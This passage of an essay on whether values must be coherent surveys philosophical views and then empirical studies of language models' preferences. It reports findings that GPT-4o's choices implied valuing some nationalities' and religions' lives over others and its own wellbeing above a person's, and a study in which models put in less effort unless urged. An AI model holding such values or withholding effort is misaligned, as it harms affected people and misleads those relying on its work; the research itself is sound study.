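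### Has Caligula made a mistake?

Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist, accepts that Caligula could be coherent and denies that he is wrong about his reasons. On her view, a judgment about what someone has reason to do is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard course taught by Selim Berker, sets out her argument step by step.

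Suppose Ann judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, knows that flying is the only way, and judges that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. Street thinks nobody could hold all three attitudes in full awareness. Anyone who claimed to hold them would not really believe that she had to get to Rome. So by Ann's own standards she has a reason to get on a plane, and this would be true even if she hadn't realised that flying is the only way. Street thinks Ann's reasons depend only on those standards, and concludes that Ann really does have that reason.

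People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. In another of the handout's examples, Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and also to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. According to Street, Beth's reasons depend on which judgment she holds more deeply, meaning how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values. If she cares more deeply about a long life, she has conclusive reason to leave the chili, even though she thinks she has conclusive reason to eat it.

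A real tyrant would probably be making much the same mistake as Beth, because cruel people usually also care about things their cruelty endangers, such as their friendships or safety. But the ideally coherent Caligula has no deeper value for anyone to appeal to. Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torture people and no reason to change. The rest of us can still loathe him and have excellent reasons to stop him.

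In a handout, Berker objects to inferring what Ann really has reason to do from what she has reason to do by her own lights. Suppose Ann judges that Bob has conclusive reason to get to Rome. By Ann's lights, Bob then has a reason to get on a plane. It doesn't follow that he really has one, because Ann could be wrong about Bob. Perhaps she has an authority over her own reasons that she lacks over his, but that is a substantive claim about reasons, and an analysis of what it means to value something doesn't establish it. The objection also applies to anyone who treats coherence as the whole standard of good values, because doing so is itself a judgment about values that no test of coherence can support.

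Realists think that some facts about reasons don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For them, Caligula has a strong reason not to torture people and fails to see it. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) adopts G. E. Moore's point that two people could agree on every scientific fact and still disagree about morality. The person who is wrong need not be ignorant, confused or illogical.

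Realists have trouble explaining how anyone detects such facts. Street argues that evolution shaped our basic values according to what helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched moral facts that are independent of our attitudes. Gibbard finds nothing in a scientific picture of human beings that would let us detect such facts. He suggests that judgments about what someone ought to do are more like plans than descriptions. On this view, to think that Caligula ought not to torture people is roughly to plan not to torture people if one were in his place and had his cruel desires. We can make that plan without supposing that Caligula has contradicted himself.

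An assessor doesn't have to choose among these theories. Street, Gibbard and the realists disagree about whether Caligula has made a mistake, but they all think his attitudes could be coherent. Anyone considering his advice would need to know his values, and on all three views they couldn't learn those from a high coherence score.

### Indifference to Tuesdays

Torture is so horrifying that we might mistake our condemnation of Caligula's cruelty for a criticism of his reasoning. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who harms only himself. He cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs that might explain this. He knows that the agony will be worse, that he will feel it himself, and that Tuesday is just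 a name on a calendar. Parfit calls the man's preference irrational because it rests only on the fact that the agony will happen on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it.

The man may not be coherent. Parfit says that during each Tuesday he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would, so his preferences must reverse at midnight. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, reports Street's observation that the man's earlier and later selves would in effect be at war. A trader could use him as a money pump, charging him on Monday to swap a nearly painless operation on Wednesday for an agonising one on Tuesday, and charging him again on Tuesday morning to swap back. A tester who questioned him on both days would notice the reversal.

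We can make the man coherent over time by supposing that he doesn't mind the pain on the Tuesday itself either. But then it is less clear that he is in agony, since minding pain is a large part of what makes it so bad. A coherent version of him is therefore harder to imagine than it first seems, and his preference looks less foolish.

A tester who also called the man incoherent for treating similar cases differently would be assuming that the day of a pain doesn't matter, and he thinks it does. Parfit gives similar examples. One man gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home and nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. Another cares half as much about anything that will happen more than a year from now. He would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months than two weeks in 11 months, because for him the three weeks count as only one and a half.

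Many people care more about their own community than about strangers, and few would call this irrational. Parfit objects to drawing the line at exactly one mile. To mark the man down for this, a tester has to judge that a mile is an arbitrary boundary and that community membership is not, which is a judgment about what matters. Robustness tests also depend on such judgments, because someone has to decide which details of a question are irrelevant before checking whether changing them changes the answer.

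Chappell explains in *Parfit's Ethics* that subjectivists think our reasons come from our desires, and that in the simplest versions of the view those desires cannot themselves be rational or irrational. Some subjectivists count only the desires a person would have if he knew the facts and thought clearly. They might hope that indifference to Tuesdays would disappear then.

Parfit replies that this depends on what "thinking clearly" means. If the definition excludes anyone who is indifferent to Tuesdays, subjectivists have admitted that the desire is irrational in itself. If it doesn't, they are only predicting that clear thinkers won't have it. The prediction may be correct, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with a clear thinker who did have the desire.

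### Does reflection improve values or only tidy them?

Most people's values are less coherent than Caligula's, and they can hope that working through the conflicts will make their values better as well as more coherent. This hope is behind reflective equilibrium, the method that Lazar borrows from Rawls. The method goes back to the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used it to explain how we justify rules of reasoning. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he wrote that we amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

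John Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to morality. He started from "considered judgments", which people make calmly, with confidence, and without standing to gain from the answer, such as the judgment that religious intolerance is unjust. We then look for principles that account for these judgments, and where the two conflict we revise whichever we are less sure of. Suppose a woman thinks that people must always keep their promises, but also that a doctor should miss a lunch she promised to attend if she comes across an injured cyclist who needs help. The woman will probably decide that promises have exceptions, and thinking about the doctor seems to have improved her principle.

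Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), objected that the method may only reshuffle our prejudices. Agreement among moral beliefs, like agreement among witnesses, supports them only if they already had some credibility, and believing them doesn't make them credible.

A landlord in the 1950s might turn away ten people because of their race, and think that he was right to refuse nine of them but wrong to refuse the tenth, a decorated soldier. The principle that landlords may refuse tenants because of their race fits nine of his judgments, while the principle that they must never do so fits only one. If he tried to keep as many of his judgments as possible, he would adopt the racist principle and stop feeling guilty about the soldier, which would make his views more coherent but morally worse.

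Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpen the objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the claim that we are morally required to kill people at random from time to time. He could follow the method of reflective equilibrium without error and still believe this at the end. So if the method starts from whatever people confidently believe, following it perfectly doesn't make their conclusions reasonable. We could instead let people start only from judgments they are justified in holding, but then much of the justification for their conclusions would come from whatever justified those starting judgments rather than from reflective equilibrium.

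Psychology gives another reason for doubt. Gibbard's lectures open with Jonathan Haidt's research, which found that people mostly reach moral conclusions through quick emotional reactions and then argue for them like lawyers defending a client. If people find their principles this way, the principles will fit their verdicts because people chose them to fit. Haidt accepts that moral reasoning sometimes works, but only when people have enough time, want to be accurate, have no prior verdict to defend and are not motivated by a wish to be coherent. The last condition is awkward for a method that consists of making judgments cohere.

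Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that considered judgments have some credibility of their own, because Rawls's conditions exclude judgments made in anger or for personal gain. Gibbard remarks that some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun, are so clear that stating them seems pointless. He thinks that if people have any moral knowledge, it must ultimately rest on intuitions. But calm and impartial people can share a prejudice, and the landlord might feel the same about flats owned by someone he has never met.

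Another reply is that people's moral views should fit with much more than each other. Norman Daniels argued in 1979 for a "wide" reflective equilibrium, which also includes background theories about psychology, society and what people are like. This helps against prejudices that depend on factual mistakes. If the landlord thinks that tenants of some races don't pay their rent, he may find from his own accounts that he is wrong. It doesn't help against Caligula, because he has no factual mistakes to correct.

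Critics have also complained that the method is too vague for anyone to say where it leads. In reply, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, turns it into rules that a computer can follow. Their imaginary agent starts with commitments, such as that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others. She chooses a set of principles, called a theory, to systematise her commitments. She then adjusts them to fit the theory, reconsiders the theory, and so on.

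The model scores the agent's position on how well her theory accounts for her commitments, how simple the theory is, and how faithful she has been to her initial commitments. The theory scores worse for each commitment it contradicts or fails to imply, and for each implication she hasn't accepted. Beisbart and colleagues ran simple examples and found that adjusting the theory and commitments to fit each other can improve an agent's commitments.

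So the method can be stated precisely, and it can change people's views. But all three parts of the score compare the agent's views with one another or with her earlier views. The landlord would get credit for a theory that accounts for his commitments and for having given up only one of them. He would lose no points for the racism in nine of those commitments.

### Doing the right thing against one's principles

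The landlord became coherent by getting rid of his uneasiness about the soldier, which was the best part of his judgment. Huckleberry Finn is the standard example of someone who keeps an attitude like this. In Mark Twain's 1884 novel, Huck is a boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is stealing. His conscience troubles him because Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never harmed him, and he paddles off to report Jim. But when two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says that he is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do right, and never considers that his principles might be wrong.

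Jonathan Bennett discussed the episode in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). He sees it as a conflict between a bad morality and a natural sympathy, in which sympathy wins. He compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who in 1943 praised his officers for enduring the sight of mass killing and remaining decent. Bennett thinks Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims but treated it as a temptation to resist. Himmler acted on his principles, with far worse results than Huck's failure to act on his. Bennett concludes that we should sometimes let our sympathies correct our principles. He doesn't think we should always follow our sympathies. For example, pity shouldn't stop us from giving a child a painful injection.

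On Bennett's account, Huck may just be lucky that his feelings led him to do the right thing. Nomy Arpaly gives him more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). During the journey Huck has seen Jim's hopes and fears and has come to treat him as a person like himself, although he would never put it that way. He is moved to help by Jim's humanity, which is also what makes helping him right. Arpaly distinguishes responding to a reason from recognising it as a reason or being able to state it, and Huck can only respond to it.

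Arpaly thinks that acting against one's own best judgment can be more rational than following it, although philosophers traditionally regard it as a clear case of irrationality. In one of her examples, Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and unhappy for reasons that show the program is wrong for her, but she never puts them together into an argument. If she leaves while still believing that she should stay, she responds correctly to her situation, even though staying would be more consistent with her judgment.

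The best way to tell Arpaly's Huck from a boy who is simply fond of his friend would be to look at more cases. If Huck would also protect a runaway he disliked, he is probably responding to something more general than friendship. If he would protect only Jim, Bennett's description fits better. An assessor running this test has to look for a pattern in what Huck does and ignore what he says about it. So coherence is useful even here, provided it is coherence among his actions. A test that compares his actions with his stated principles would mark him down for protecting Jim, which is the best thing he does in the book.

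### Values that do not form a system

Huck's principles were bad, so he would have been better off without them. Value pluralists think a person's values can conflict even when all of them are good. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that genuine goods such as liberty and equality conflict, and that no society could fully achieve all of them.

Bernard Williams described what such conflicts are like for a single person in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). If I find that two of my factual beliefs conflict and decide that one is false, I stop believing it. Conflicts about what to do can end differently. In Greek legend, King Agamemnon has to sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to war. Even if he concludes that he must do it, his duty to his daughter survives as regret, which Williams thought a decent person would feel even after making the right choice.

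Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, explains what this means for language models. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that true things form a connected web and lies don't fit into it. If so, a model could use the connections between truths to fill gaps in its training data and correct mistakes.

Queloz accepts that this can work in subjects such as geography, where truths are so closely connected that we can often work out a missing one from the others. He illustrates this with a noughts-and-crosses grid containing a single cross. If we know that the cross isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, we can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. He doubts that values work like this. We can know that honesty and kindness both matter and still be unable to work out what to tell a friend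 who has written a bad novel.

On the pluralist view, different values can't be measured in a common unit, and there is no general rule for which takes priority. We can still compare them in a particular case and have good reasons for our choice, but we have to judge which is more important there, and that judgment may not carry over to the next case. According to Queloz, a conflict between two values need not be evidence of an error, whereas a conflict between two beliefs about geography normally is, and should make us less confident in both until we find the error. If he is right, incoherence is weaker evidence of bad judgment about values than about facts.

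Queloz also criticises researchers who collected moral requirements from a language model and then filtered them to make them consistent. If truths about value conflict, filtering distorts them. It seems to follow that a very consistent set of values can be a warning sign. A hospital manager who settles every question by the cost per year of life saved will never contradict himself, but this may be because he has stopped noticing whether patients are frightened or have given their consent. Berlin feared something similar in politics. He blamed a great deal of killing on the belief that all good things must fit together in some final arrangement, because people who believe this may think no sacrifice is too great to reach it.

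How much tidy values should worry us depends on whether pluralism is true. Utilitarians think only one thing matters in the end, such as happiness or the satisfaction of preferences, so they expect good judgment to produce tidy values. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Queloz quotes, thinks we need to make our values clear and consistent before we put them into machines, and he likes utilitarianism partly because it offers a single system for weighing them. Someone who agrees with Greene will see the manager's tidy values as an achievement, though she may think the manager is measuring the wrong thing.

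Pluralism also allows less incoherence than it may seem to. Before she learns about the peanuts, Beth has a reason to eat the chili, because she wants it, and a reason not to, because it would kill her. As Berker's handout points out, these two reasons don't contradict each other. She would contradict herself only if she concluded that, all things considered, she both ought to eat it and ought not to. In the same way, a woman can coherently say that honesty is a reason to tell her friend the truth about his novel, that kindness is a reason not to, and that honesty matters more this time. So a test that penalises people for seeing reasons on both sides is a bad one, but pluralism doesn't excuse an adviser who recommends telling the friend on Monday and keeping quiet on Tuesday if nothing relevant has changed.

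Feldman and Hazlett go further in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, arguing that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. For example, a man may want his dying mother to live another month and also want her suffering to end tonight. We would probably think less of him if he gave up either wish to make his feelings consistent.

Queloz concludes that nobody can decide for another person which considerations should matter most to her. He discusses Kaleido, a language model that takes a description of a situation, lists the values that bear on it, and rates how relevant each one is and whether it counts for or against the action. Its training data came from another model, GPT-4, so its ratings are closer to an estimate of which values GPT-4 would have mentioned than to a measure of what people find relevant. Queloz thinks such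 a list is useful because it can remind people of things they had overlooked. But even a perfect list wouldn't settle whether someone should become a philosopher or a consultant if each career is better in some ways, because she would still have to decide which considerations matter most to her. People will face more decisions like this if values conflict more often.

### Why other people need coherence

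An agent whose judgment is good but incoherent can still cause trouble for the people who deal with it. If someone asked Huck what he would do about a runaway slave, he would say he'd turn the man in. A runaway who believed this would avoid the one person likely to help him. Caligula is much easier to predict, so people who know his values can at least stay away from him.

Queloz accepts that we lose trust in a speaker who asserts something and then denies it in the same conversation. He quotes Williams's remark that beliefs which keep changing for no outside reason are not really beliefs, but more like "propositional moods". Such a speaker is also difficult to hold to account. If an official has said both that hardship excuses late payment and that it doesn't, she can cite one statement or the other to defend any decision she makes.

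In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used an example to show how strongly people object to incoherent laws. Suppose a country is evenly divided about abortion, and its parliament proposes to allow it only for women born in odd years. Each side would get half of what it wants, which both might prefer to losing completely. Yet almost everyone would reject the law, because no principle anyone believes in could explain why a woman's birth year should matter. Dworkin concluded that a government owes its citizens a coherent set of principles, even when they disagree about which principles are right.

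Pluralists can accept most of this. Citizens can plan around an official who thinks that mercy and equal treatment both matter, as long as she weighs them in much the same way each time and explains any difference. This coherence is valuable to the people affected by her decisions, even if they can't learn from it whether she has the balance right.

Showing people that they have broken their own commitments can also be a powerful form of criticism, because the critic doesn't have to persuade them of any new principle. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told white Americans that their politics were "flagrantly inconsistent". They celebrated a Declaration of Independence that called all men equal, and they kept millions of people as slaves. The charge was correct, but slaveholders could remove the inconsistency as completely by rejecting equality as by freeing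 the slaves. Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the new Confederacy, rejected it in March 1861, when he said that the founders had been wrong to believe in the equality of races and that his government rested on the opposite idea.

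## Do language models have values that fit together?

Language models learn from text by people with conflicting values, so there is no obvious reason for a model's own answers about values to fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that they do, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. Later studies have confirmed part of this result and raised doubts about what it means.

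### From choices to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

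They then looked for a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Models don't always make the same choice twice, so they gave each outcome an average utility and a spread around it. The further apart two averages are, compared with the spreads, the more often the model should choose the outcome with the higher average.

Suppose a horse scores one unit more than a kayak and their spreads combine to one unit. The model should then choose the horse 84% of the time. If a flat in New York scores one unit more than the horse, with similar spreads, the model should choose the flat over the kayak 98% of the time. Researchers can calculate this without asking the model to compare the flat and the kayak, so they can test whether the utilities predict choices that weren't used to fit them.

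The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. These models also had fewer circular preferences. The largest had them in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% we would expect from random choices. More capable models were more coherent about gambles too. A 50% chance of $100 should have a utility halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing, and their answers came closer to this.

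The basic finding has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

### Ten lives for one

Some of the values that Mazeika and colleagues found were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. If the preferences are real, the greater coherence of more capable models isn't reassuring, because bad values can be coherent too.

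The figure of ten to one depends on how strongly the model's preferences vary with the number of lives, as well as with nationality. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve on which every tenfold increase adds the same amount of utility. If a tenfold increase adds 0.5, and saving one Japanese life scores 0.5 more than saving one American life, then ten American lives are worth one Japanese life. If a tenfold increase added 2 instead, the same gap would make one Japanese life worth fewer than two American lives. So a model can have an extreme exchange rate with only a modest preference between countries, if its preferences vary little with the number of lives. That insensitivity to numbers would still be a serious fault, but a different one from a strong national bias.

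Another problem is that the models had to choose one option over the other. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o compared lives in 11 of the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries.

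This suggests that the forced choices partly show how GPT-4o breaks ties. But someone who values all lives equally and uses nationality only to break ties would still save ten people rather than one. The experiment averaged answers on a scale and didn't estimate exchange rates, so it doesn't explain the ten-to-one figure. GPT-4o's training may also have taught it to say "No preference" about nationalities, whatever it would otherwise choose.

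Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and treated this as expressing indifference. Counting such answers as a 50–50 split made the utilities fit better. This handles ties when a model habitually chooses one letter, but not when it always breaks them in favour of the same country.

They also tested superficial changes and found that the utilities were similar in seven languages, with different wording and labels, and after long stretches of unrelated computer code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tried a larger change in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They had five models make the choices either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

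The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

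Some of this variation is chance, since any five estimates will differ somewhat. And a model writing a Reddit post may choose what it thinks a Reddit user would say, without any change in its own values. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. Either way, we can probably rely on a model to rank saving a life above receiving money, but not on a precise figure for how much money a life is worth to it.

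### What a good fit leaves out

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise a more basic objection, which they credit to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs. Finding a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices is easy, so finding one doesn't show that the chooser has values that will extend to new cases.

Taken literally, the objection is too strong. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and no set of 500 averages and spreads could predict random choices between them. A utility function can fit circular choices only if it treats an outcome differently depending on the alternative. For example, the shopper who prefers strawberries to apples, apples to cherries and cherries to strawberries would have to count strawberries instead of apples as a different outcome from strawberries instead of cherries. Mazeika and colleagues didn't allow this, so their utility functions could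 have failed to fit the models' choices.

But a model could pass these coherence tests without having anything we would call values. Suppose it always chose the outcome with the longer description. Its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function fitted to some of them would perfectly predict the rest. Its ranking would also stay much the same if the descriptions were translated, since longer descriptions tend to stay longer. However, we couldn't use the ranking to predict how the model would judge a better or worse version of the same outcome, because that would depend on how long each description was.

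The results on gambles are harder to dismiss, because the utilities of the prizes had to predict the model's preferences about something new. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. So the utilities predict some choices in a different format, though still among the same outcomes.

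### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's choices extend sensibly to new outcomes. If someone prefers a flat to a horse, she should normally also prefer a better flat to the horse. The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study that could become better or worse by degrees. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven rungs with the original in the middle. People reviewed the ladders and revised 35 of them, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked all 146. The researchers kept the 100 that passed three different checks.

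They compared every rung with each of 30 other outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order. Each ladder therefore had a curve of seven win rates, one per rung, against each outcome, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one rung to the next.

Suppose a ladder of seven flats runs from a damp one with a broken heater up to a beautiful one overlooking a park, and a model chooses between each flat and a horse. If the flats, from worst to best, beat the horse 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 times out of 20, the curve passes. If the fifth flat wins only 9 times, the curve fails, because the model chose it less often than the worse flat just below it. When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one about 97% of the time, so a different ranking of the flats usually doesn't explain a failure. The model would usually choose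 the fifth flat over the fourth, yet it chose the fifth over the horse less often.

On average, 59.5% of curves passed. GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model, scored 10.1%. Six models took the test both with and without a chain of thought:

| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
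| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal. It made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and GLM did worse with it. Half the models in the table are GPT-5.4 models, so the large gains may reflect how OpenAI trained them more than the effect of reasoning in general.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Ministral 3B, a very small model, scored 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, may make the small model more coherent than the large one, but they didn't test this. Their finding about size is compatible with the trend that Mazeika and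 colleagues found, because the two studies measured different kinds of coherence, and it shows that one kind can improve without the other.

Most of the failures were probably small, since the best-fitting curve that moved in only one direction explained 93% of the variation in win rates, on average. For 95% of the combinations of model and ladder, knowing the rung also helped to predict choices the researchers had held back. The models clearly responded to how good the outcomes were, but not always consistently from one rung to the next.

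A test this strict can also fail a coherent model because of noise. If all the choices were independent random draws, a model whose true win rates exactly matched the first flat-and-horse curve would fail more than half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by setting the models to give their most probable answer instead of drawing at random. But they scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B", so its curves may have failed because of tiny dips that would not have shown up in written answers. The rung helped to predict the base model's choices on 99 of the 100 ladders, so its score of 10% does not show that it chose at random.

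### Passing without changing one's mind

A model that preferred the horse to every flat would also pass, because its seven win rates would all be zero and so would never fall. A model that always answered "A" would pass too, because swapping the order of the options would give every flat a win rate of 50%. Like the forecaster who always says 50%, it would be consistent because its answer never changes.

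This matters for the top score. Ajayi and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6's average curves were strikingly flat. They also used a statistical test to count the curves that rose by more than chance could easily explain. With reasoning, 58.0% of Opus's curves did, the lowest share among the 16 model versions. Since 80.1% of its curves passed, at least 22% of all its curves must have passed without a reliable rise, which is more than a quarter of those that passed.

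Across the 16 versions, those with a larger share of curves that never fell tended to have a smaller share that reliably rose (the correlation is −0.54), and Opus is an extreme case. Apart from the base model, GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had the smallest share of curves that never fell, but 86.1% of its curves reliably rose. Ranking the models by the share that reliably rose would put Nano near the top and Opus last.

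A flat curve isn't necessarily a fault. If the alternative were a nuclear war, no improvement in the flat should make any difference, and Opus may have had firmer views about which outcomes mattered most. But we can't tell from such a comparison whether the model's values fit together, because a sensible model and one that ignored the flat's quality would give the same answers. A better test would use alternatives chosen for each ladder and model, so that the model valued each one more than the worst rung and less than the best. A coherent model would then have to change its choice somewhere on the way up.

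Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the ladders. In one of the three checks, GPT-5.5 judged each step of a ladder ten times on whether it changed only the intended feature. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed, and 22 clearly failed. The other 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers kept them eligible because they wanted strong evidence before dropping a ladder. So at least 91 of the final 100 ladders may have a step that also changes something else. If the fifth flat is sunnier than the fourth but in a busier city, a model could have a good reason to like it less.

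This makes the results for particular subjects hard to interpret. Models with reasoning passed on 89% of curves about life and species, but only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Four ladders were about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion. All 30 of a model's curves about religion therefore used the same seven sentences, and one awkward sentence could have made most of them fail.

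If the differences are real, they have at least two possible explanations. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about religion and freedom than about saving lives, and that models reproduce the contradictions in what people have written. Lazar suggests that post-training gives a model a coherent character only on subjects close to those it covers, and that on other subjects the model reverts to the jumble of characters in the base model. He plans to test this. If he is right, more post-training on religion would make models' answers about it more coherent, even if people still disagreed.

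### Does trust require coherence?

Ajayi and colleagues care about coherence because of an argument about trust that Lazar also makes in his essay. To trust an agent, we need to know that its values are reasonable, meaning that society can accept them, and coherent. An agent with unreasonable values is dangerous however predictable it is. If an agent's values are incoherent, we can infer little from its past choices about what it will do next. Developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will face, so they need some way to predict what it will do in the rest.

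The argument is right that good behaviour in tests is not enough, but an agent can be predictable without being coherent. A model that always answers "A" gives incoherent answers about its values, since whether it prefers the horse or the flat depends on which comes first. Yet anyone who has noticed the habit can predict its next answer. The base model in the ladder study was also fairly predictable, even though 90% of its curves failed.

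Lazar could reply that such patterns hold only within the test. If we know only that a model always answers "A", we can't predict what it will choose when the options are unlabelled. If we know that it judges flats by their quality, we can predict how it will judge one that is new to it. Coherence is useful because it lets us predict choices from reasons.

Several sets of values can fit the same choices. Suppose a shopping assistant has always recommended the cheaper of two similar products. It may care about saving its user money, or it may favour products with many reviews, which so far have also been the cheaper ones. Both explanations are coherent, and they predict different recommendations only when the cheaper product has fewer reviews. A tester can check this by varying price and reviews separately, but only after thinking of reviews as a possible explanation. Coherence in the cases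 tested therefore gives some support to predictions about new cases, but not enough to justify trust in situations nobody has imagined.

The argument also assumes that the values a model expresses guide what it does. Lazar says the ladder study was not meant to show this, and that we shouldn't expect models to act on the preferences they state in forced choices. Zhou and Ackerman looked for such a connection by asking seven models to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was the best. The outcome was sometimes near the top of that model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

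Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the better outcome 51.2% of the time, about what we would expect by chance. When the researchers told the models how important it was to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models hadn't already been doing their best for both outcomes. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the study still shows that we can fit a very accurate utility function to a model's choices and be unable to predict from it how hard the model will work.

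People are often incoherent, and we trust many of them anyway. Lazar argues that courts, employers, neighbours and our shared psychology constrain people's behaviour when their values don't. He thinks AI systems might one day have substitutes for these, but he doesn't want human failings to limit what we ask of machines. This is a good reason to want coherent models. But his argument also implies that an incoherent agent can be trustworthy if enough other things constrain it, so coherence is one way to earn trust but isn't always necessary.

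### Asking a model what clean water is worth

The ladder test relies on a single assumption, that a model should prefer better versions of an outcome. Economists have many such assumptions about what should change people's choices. They often need to know the value of things nobody sells, such as a clean river, so they ask people how they would vote on an imaginary policy that would cost them a certain amount. Because economists can't look up the right answer, they have developed ways of judging whether the replies are believable over several decades. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies these methods to language models.

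Alexander and Kling used a published survey about water quality in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. The survey rates water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extremely degraded. They told six models that they were advising a family of four and asked whether the family should vote for a policy that would improve the water but add a yearly tax for five years. They varied the policy, the area, the tax and the family's income, and asked each question ten times. The adviser role matters because a family that offers less money for more clean water may just have odd tastes, but an adviser who recommends this has made a mistake.

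Economic theory predicts how the votes should change, though not what clean water is worth. The first prediction is that fewer votes should be in favour as the tax rises. With a family income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still recommended it 87% of the time at $3,000. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, recommended it less and less often as the tax rose, falling to 0% and 8% of the time respectively at $3,000.

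Haiku's votes would form a perfectly flat curve, which would pass the ladder test but fails here because the theory requires the answer to change. This doesn't necessarily mean Haiku thinks clean water is worth any price. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and the researchers hadn't yet tried the opposite order, so a habit of choosing the second option could explain its answers.

For the other tests, Alexander and Kling assumed that the most a model thought the family should pay was the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes. A policy that brings all the water up to at least Level 2 does everything that a policy for Level 3 does and more, so it should be worth at least as much. The models valued it at less only once. They also never recommended that a richer family pay less, and always put a lower value on a distant area than on the family's own. But many of these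 comparisons were easy to pass, because if a model still supported a policy at $3,000, the highest tax in the survey, no other policy could score above it.

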